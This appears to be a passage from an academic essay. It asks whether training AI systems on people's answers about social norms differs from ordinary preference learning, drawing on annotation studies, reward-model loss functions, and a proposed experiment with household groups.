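The agreement also covers less than the reductionist needs, because both unpaid questions were about norms. Even people who gave their own view were judging what was socially appropriate. Nobody was asked how much they would like to keep the money, and the behavior of Krupka and Weber's players suggests that those answers would have been quite different. For a settled norm, a developer can probably leave "most people" out of the question but has to keep "appropriate".

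### A preference with a condition

Bicchieri's strict definition of a norm includes a preference for following it if others follow it and think one should. The reductionist may take this to mean that Bicchieri concedes the content claim.

Suppose three guests would all enjoy the last slice. The first follows a norm in Bicchieri's sense, the second copies whatever others do, and the third believes it is morally wrong to take the last of anything.

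| What the guest believes about the others | Norm follower | Copier | Guest with a conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| They leave it and think one should | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| They leave it but wouldn't mind | Takes it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| They think one should leave it but take it themselves | Takes it | Takes it | Leaves it |
| They take it and wouldn't mind | Takes it | Takes it | Leaves it |

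Only the first row occurs at an ordinary dinner, and all three guests behave alike in it. Their choices there would lead to the same prediction for each guest, and that prediction would be wrong as soon as they ate with people who had different habits. Catola, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2021), in *Personal norms in the online public good game*, make the same distinction by calling personal normative beliefs "unconditional" and measuring them separately from the two expectations.

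Bicchieri does concede that following a norm expresses a preference. A developer could learn the whole table from comparison data by asking each guest what she would choose to do under each set of beliefs. Those choices would still not reveal which row the guests are in tonight, because that depends on what they believe about one another. Asking "What would most people here say?" provides part of that missing information. The guests' preferences are then expressed in their decisions whether to comply with the norm, rather than in their answers about it.

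The Saudi experiment fits this account well. A man who supported women's work but signed his wife up only after learning that his neighbours agreed may have had the same conditional preference throughout. His belief about what his neighbours thought is what changed. Saying that he at first preferred his wife to stay at home would match his initial choice but mislead readers about the reason for it.

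A more ambitious reductionist could try to derive the norms themselves from preferences. *Norms and norm change* (Alger, 2025) presents a mathematical model of people motivated by their own gain, by a Kantian moral concern, and by whether they sacrifice more or less than others do. These preferences determine what each person considers morally right and how many others must cooperate before she will. If the model is correct, preferences explain why people have the norms they do. But someone who needs 60 per cent of the others to cooperate won't do so herself if she believes that only 40 per cent will, and her preferences don't include that belief. We would therefore still need to ask people what they expect of each other.

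### The question that is missing

Opinions and expectations probably diverge most on subjects that people avoid discussing. In another national survey, Bursztyn and colleagues found that men who often discussed women's work with male friends and relatives misjudged other men's views very little, while those who rarely discussed it misjudged them badly. Eight friends who eat together every week should know each other's table manners, but they may know much less about what the others think of lending money to relatives or reading a partner's messages. A developer therefore has more reason to ask about both opinions and expectations on those subjects.

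None of these studies asked the same person what she would like, what she thinks is right and what she thinks others consider right, all on one scale. Bašić and Verrina measured both kinds of belief about what is right, but they used choices in place of what people would like, and choices already reflect all three. Most of the evidence comes from dividing small sums of money, where researchers can easily assume that people want more for themselves. They would have to ask people what they want in other cases, such as who gets the last slice of cake or how a chatbot should reply.

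An experiment could combine this with the correction the Saudi men received. Researchers could ask every guest all three questions, truthfully tell half of them that most people at the table wouldn't mind, and then ask again. If the content claim is wrong, the guests' answers about the others should change while their answers about how much they would like the cake stay the same. If their answers about the cake changed just as much, the reductionist would have the evidence the content claim still lacks.

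## Whether the difference matters when an AI system is trained

Even if the guests' answers about one another changed while their answers about cake stayed the same, a developer could still use either set for ordinary training, because the Bradley-Terry formula works on picks regardless of the question. According to the pipeline claim, a developer who wants norms therefore needs to change only the question.

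But the developer also has to choose whom to ask, decide which answers to trust, and turn conflicting answers into a training label. Coyne argues that these decisions depend on what the annotators are there to do, which developers rarely make explicit.

### Three roles for annotators

Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may give evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they may exercise authority, meaning that the designers should act on their answers because the annotators represent the public, as a small legislature would.

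A developer wondering whether a chatbot may tell guests to take the last slice could ask an annotator "Does this reply fit our policy?", "Would most people find this reply rude?" or "Should the chatbot be allowed to say this?" The annotator could answer yes to all three without contradicting herself.

| Role | Whom to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who tend to answer as the designers would | Compare them with the designers' own answers | One verdict, with disagreement treated as noise |
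| Giving evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | See whether annotators agree with each other | Usually one verdict |
| Giving evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Not by agreement with each other or with the designers | The share of annotators who gave each answer |
| Exercising authority | A random, representative group | Not by agreement with each other or with the designers | By a fair procedure, such as a majority vote |

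OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the early InstructGPT models to their own preferences. They also tended to reject prospective annotators who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. That is sensible if annotators are meant to apply the designers' judgment, but it would invalidate a survey of public opinion. Coyne also criticises OpenAI's instruction to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", because annotators can't tell whose idea of harm to apply.

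As a remedy, Coyne proposes collecting and combining answers separately for each quality the developer cares about. The designers' judgment may be enough for tone, while offensiveness calls for evidence about the community. This involves much more than rewording a question. But Coyne's argument is philosophical and includes no training experiment, so it can't show how much better the resulting system would be.

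### One reply, ten annotators, two labels

Suppose a chatbot tells a guest to take the last slice, and a developer asks ten annotators whether the advice is acceptable. Seven say yes and three say no.

If the annotators are extending the designers' judgment, there is only one view to find, and the three are probably mistaken about it. The developer takes the majority answer and stores a label of 1. If the annotators are a sample of the community, the split itself is what the developer wants to know, so the label is 0.7. The usual training loss for a yes-or-no judgment is

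$$L = -\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

where *y* is the label and *p* is the probability of a yes that the model predicts. The loss is smallest when *p* equals *y*. The first label therefore pushes the model towards certainty, while the second teaches it to predict 70 per cent. If the developer wants the chatbot to add a warning whenever more than a quarter of people would object, the second model would trigger the warning and the first wouldn't.

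A majority vote would also give a label of 1 if the annotators had authority, but the three who said "no" would then be outvoted rather than mistaken. The developer might give them extra weight if they belonged to a minority that the decision affected more than other people. If each of their votes counted three times, "no" would win nine to seven and the label would be 0.

The reductionist can point out that the formula stayed the same throughout. A developer who stores the ten answers separately doesn't need to calculate 0.7, because the average loss over the ten records is smallest at that value. Ordinary training can learn the split, provided the developer keeps it in the data.

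However, 0.7 is the right label only if the annotators gave their own views. Suppose the developer asks whether most people would accept the advice, and 60 per cent of the community would. Ten well-informed annotators would all say yes, and the label would be 1. Seven yeses out of ten would mean that annotators were unsure what the majority thought, not that 70 per cent of people accept the advice. Coyne recommends percentage labels both for a sample of the community and for people who are good at judging its views, but these labels seem to suit only the sample. A developer who asks annotators what other people think should ask them to estimate the percentage who would accept the advice.

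### Facts and violations

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) provide the clearest evidence that a different question can produce a different model. They wrote a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet policy for an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. Each prohibited three features. For example, a meal broke the policy if it had a high sugar content, a significant amount of fried food, or less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables.

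For each policy, the researchers collected 2,000 images or comments. Twenty people saw the policy and said whether the item broke it. Another twenty didn't see the policy and said only whether each feature was present. The researchers counted a violation whenever a person in this second group said that at least one feature was present.

Logically, the two methods should give the same result, but asking about features identified more violations. The share of people whose answers implied a violation differed by an average of about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and up to 20 for meals and pets. People who had seen the policy were also less likely to report each feature, for 11 of the 12, so the difference isn't only due to three questions giving people three chances to say yes. Telling the people who hadn't seen the policy what the judgments were for didn't remove the difference.

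Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on each set of labels and tested them on new items against the labels from people who had seen the policy. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and reported too many violations. The loss of accuracy was about the same as from corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the training data. For comments, replacing the factual labels improved a small model's accuracy by 5.5 per cent, whereas keeping them and switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1 per cent. These results were noisy, and the effect of the labels was not significant in every test, but the excess of violations appeared again in a larger existing collection of comments.

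The test favoured the model trained on people's verdicts, because the researchers scored both models against verdicts of the same kind. This is fair if the aim is to reproduce those verdicts, but it doesn't show that they are better. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people gave borderline items the benefit of the doubt because a wrong verdict could harm someone.

The study also compared questions about facts with questions about violations, rather than preferences with norms, and the researchers supplied the rules. Its narrower result for the measurement objection is that a model can learn different things from answers to two questions that seem interchangeable.

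Any change to the task might have had the same effect. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, using five versions of the task that differed only in layout and order. The share of hate speech labels ranged from 26.8 per cent, when both questions appeared on one screen, to 33.5 per cent, when annotators labelled all their tweets for hate speech before starting on offensive language. Models trained on the five sets of labels made somewhat different predictions, but a model did no better when its test labels came from the same version of the task as its training labels.

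Layout therefore seems to change people's answers without teaching a model a distinct standard, whereas Balagopalan and colleagues' models did learn one. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison. Using language models as annotators doesn't avoid the problem, since *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) reports that task design changes their labels too, and that the size and direction of the change differ across seven models.

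### Personal feelings and written criteria

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues distinguish descriptive annotation, which collects annotators' own beliefs, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply one belief stated in guidelines. To illustrate the difference, they had three groups of 20 people in Britain label the same 200 tweets.

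| Question | Guidance | Average agreement between two annotators | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Agreement of 73.9 per cent is roughly what a 17 to 3 split on every tweet would produce. The researchers deliberately picked tweets that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so agreement on ordinary tweets would probably be higher.

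Asking about criteria instead of feelings made no detectable difference to agreement until people also received the detailed guidelines. This counts against expecting much from rewording a question, as the reductionist does. It fits the case for codified norms better, because the guidelines gave annotators information that the question alone didn't. But high agreement shows only that people applied the same text, which may reflect only the designers' standard. Röttger and colleagues didn't train models on the three sets of labels, so we can only guess at the effect on a trained system.

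### Guessing what offends other people

In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) asked annotators about other people's views, which neither of the previous experiments did. About 750 Americans rated 2,310 YouTube comments on political news. Democrats, Republicans and Independents said how offensive they found each comment, then how offensive they thought people from each of the other two groups would find it. The researchers could check these guesses against the other groups' own ratings.

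Republicans were the worst at predicting what would offend others, and Democrats and Independents were also poor at predicting what would offend Republicans. Yet Democrats and Independents agreed with each other about what would offend Republicans more than any other pair agreed about the third group. A developer who treated agreement as a sign of quality would have accepted their guesses and trained a model on their shared errors.

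This is good evidence that answers about norms can be wrong in ways a developer can detect. It gives less support for using such answers as training data. Weerasooriya and colleagues paid a flat 10 cents per comment, so careful guesses earned nothing extra, and they didn't train a model on the guesses. When they asked ChatGPT to predict what would offend each group, its answers agreed more with existing automated classifiers than with people.

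In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, researchers asked 11 language models what share of people would agree with each of 400 rules of thumb. The models chose from five options, from under 1 per cent to over 90 per cent, and the researchers measured how many steps each answer was from the most common human estimate. When the models were given a table explaining the options, the average distance ranged from about 0.4 to 1.5 steps, depending on the model and the source of the rules. On rules drawn from online confessions, adding a short description to each percentage increased the smallest Llama model's distance from 0.77 to 2.56 steps.

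Every model came closest to the estimates of people under 40, and eight of the 11 came closest to those of people earning $75,000 to $100,000. Only 15 of the 100 annotators were in that income band, so the second result could easily be due to chance. A more basic problem is that the annotators' estimates agreed with each other no better than chance, which makes the most common estimate a poor standard for judging models. The number of people who agree with a rule can in principle be checked, but these annotators showed little sign of knowing it. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers only prompted them, so the study doesn't show what training on such answers would do.

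### Asking better questions

The reductionist can accept all these results and reply that developers should keep preference learning but ask people better questions. Balagopalan and colleagues trained both sets of models with the same architectures and loss, so one set did better only because it learned from better labels.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes attempts to get people to compare options as a training method assumes they do, rather than changing the method to suit people. Every training method relies on some such assumption. In one of the paper's examples, a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. One clip may score more points while another shows better driving decisions. The usual method assumes that people pick the clip with more points,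 and an alternative assumes that they pick the one with better decisions. To bring people's answers into line with the chosen assumption, the researchers showed them the relevant scores, trained them or reworded the question.

All three approaches worked in at least one setting. Rewording the questions took the least effort, but its effects were significant only for some assumptions in some settings. Training people worked well at first, but the effect disappeared for one of the assumptions when they had to apply the training to a new task, perhaps because they were tired. The reductionist can therefore try asking better questions, but they won't reliably solve the problem. The approach also assumes that people's underlying preferences stay the same and only the way they express them changes. But a guest who reports a table rule that she thinks is silly isn't expressing her own preference.

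### What a norm-based method would have to add

Norm-based training has to use people's answers in a way that preference learning normally doesn't. Otherwise, it only changes the question people are asked.

Training could use the fact that answers about others can be wrong. A developer could survey a small sample of the community, see how often each annotator guesses the majority view correctly, and weight the annotators accordingly. If their mistakes are independent and yes and no are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for an annotator who is right with probability *q* is log(*q*/(1 − *q*)). Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time outweighs five people who are right 60 per cent of the time. Developers already drop annotators who disagree with the designers, but here the community would supply the correct answers, so the designers could turn out to be wrong as well.

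It could also limit each answer to the group it describes. If one household leaves the last slice and another eats it, a model trained on their pooled answers gives the two answers equal probability, which is wrong for both households. The reductionist can add a description of the household to the message, but that means accepting that the label is valid only for that household.

The most substantial addition would be to treat some norms as limits that a system can't trade for other benefits. An ordinary reward model gives each reply one number. Suppose that telling a woman her brother's blood test result scores 8 for helpfulness and declining scores 3. With a penalty of 6 for breaching confidentiality, disclosure scores 2 and the assistant declines. But if the result is so useful to her that disclosure scores 10 before the penalty, it scores 4 and the assistant discloses it. A limit works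 differently:

$$\text{choose the reply } x \text{ with the highest } H(x), \text{ provided that } V(x) \le c$$

Here *H* is helpfulness, *V* is the probability that the reply breaks the norm, and *c* is the highest probability the developer will accept. The assistant can't make the disclosure unless *V* is no higher than *c*, however useful the disclosure is.

This changes the training method, but answers about norms don't tell the developer when to use it. Krupka and Weber's players gave up only about $5 to act appropriately, so people do trade some norms against money. Even medical confidentiality has exceptions. A defender of norms still has to say which ones should work as limits, and a rating of "very inappropriate" isn't enough to show this. Coyne argues that every method faces a related difficulty, because any single reward already weighs one value against another and somebody has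 to decide the weights.

### An experiment that could tell the two sides apart

A fair test would ask matched questions about preferences and norms, then compare the resulting models on something that neither question asked about. It could work like this:

1. Recruit 60 groups whose members know each other, such as households, sports clubs and small offices, and choose groups with different customs.
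2. Write requests that a member might send to a chatbot about life in the group, each with two possible replies.
3. Randomly ask half of each group "Which reply would you rather get?" and the other half "Which reply would most members find more appropriate?"
4. Train two copies of the same reward model, one on each set of picks, with equal numbers of records. Every record includes a description of the group and, in some cases, what its members have recently learned about each other's views.
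5. Have members follow some of the replies, and record whether anyone objects.

Both halves should see the same layout, receive the same pay, and hear the same explanation of how the developer will use their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite findings that annotators who believe they are shaping a system sometimes override their own judgment to teach it a norm.

Objections from other members are a better test than either set of answers, because neither model was trained on the objections. The researchers should also record how well the advice satisfied the person who asked, since a model could avoid every objection by giving useless advice.

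In the last part of the test, the researchers would find customs that members wrongly believe the others care about, and tell the group the truth. They would give both models the same sentence reporting this. The correction should change the members' objections but have little effect on their own wishes.

| Test | Reductionist's prediction | Norm side's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| New requests from familiar groups | Both models predict objections equally well | Little or no difference |
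| Requests from new groups with different customs | Both predict equally well | The model trained on norm answers predicts better |
| Familiar groups after members learn what the others think | Both adjust equally well | The model trained on norm answers adjusts, and the other mostly keeps its old ranking |

The difference might be small. If one model predicted objections correctly 70 per cent of the time and the other 75 per cent, the researchers would need about 1,250 separate test cases for each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Testing both models on the same cases would reduce that number, but cases from the same group aren't independent, which would increase it.

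If the model trained on norm answers did better, that wouldn't refute a reductionist who claims only that ordinary training can extract the information in those answers, because both models used ordinary training. To test that claim, the researchers would need a third model of the same size, trained on the same norm answers but with annotators weighted by accuracy. They would then train two chatbots, one with the ordinary reward model and the best penalty for breaking norms they could find, and the other with the third model and a fixed limit on violations.

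The reductionist predicts that the two chatbots will draw the same number of objections if they are equally helpful. The norm side predicts that the second will draw fewer, mainly on requests where breaking the norm would be unusually useful to the person asking.
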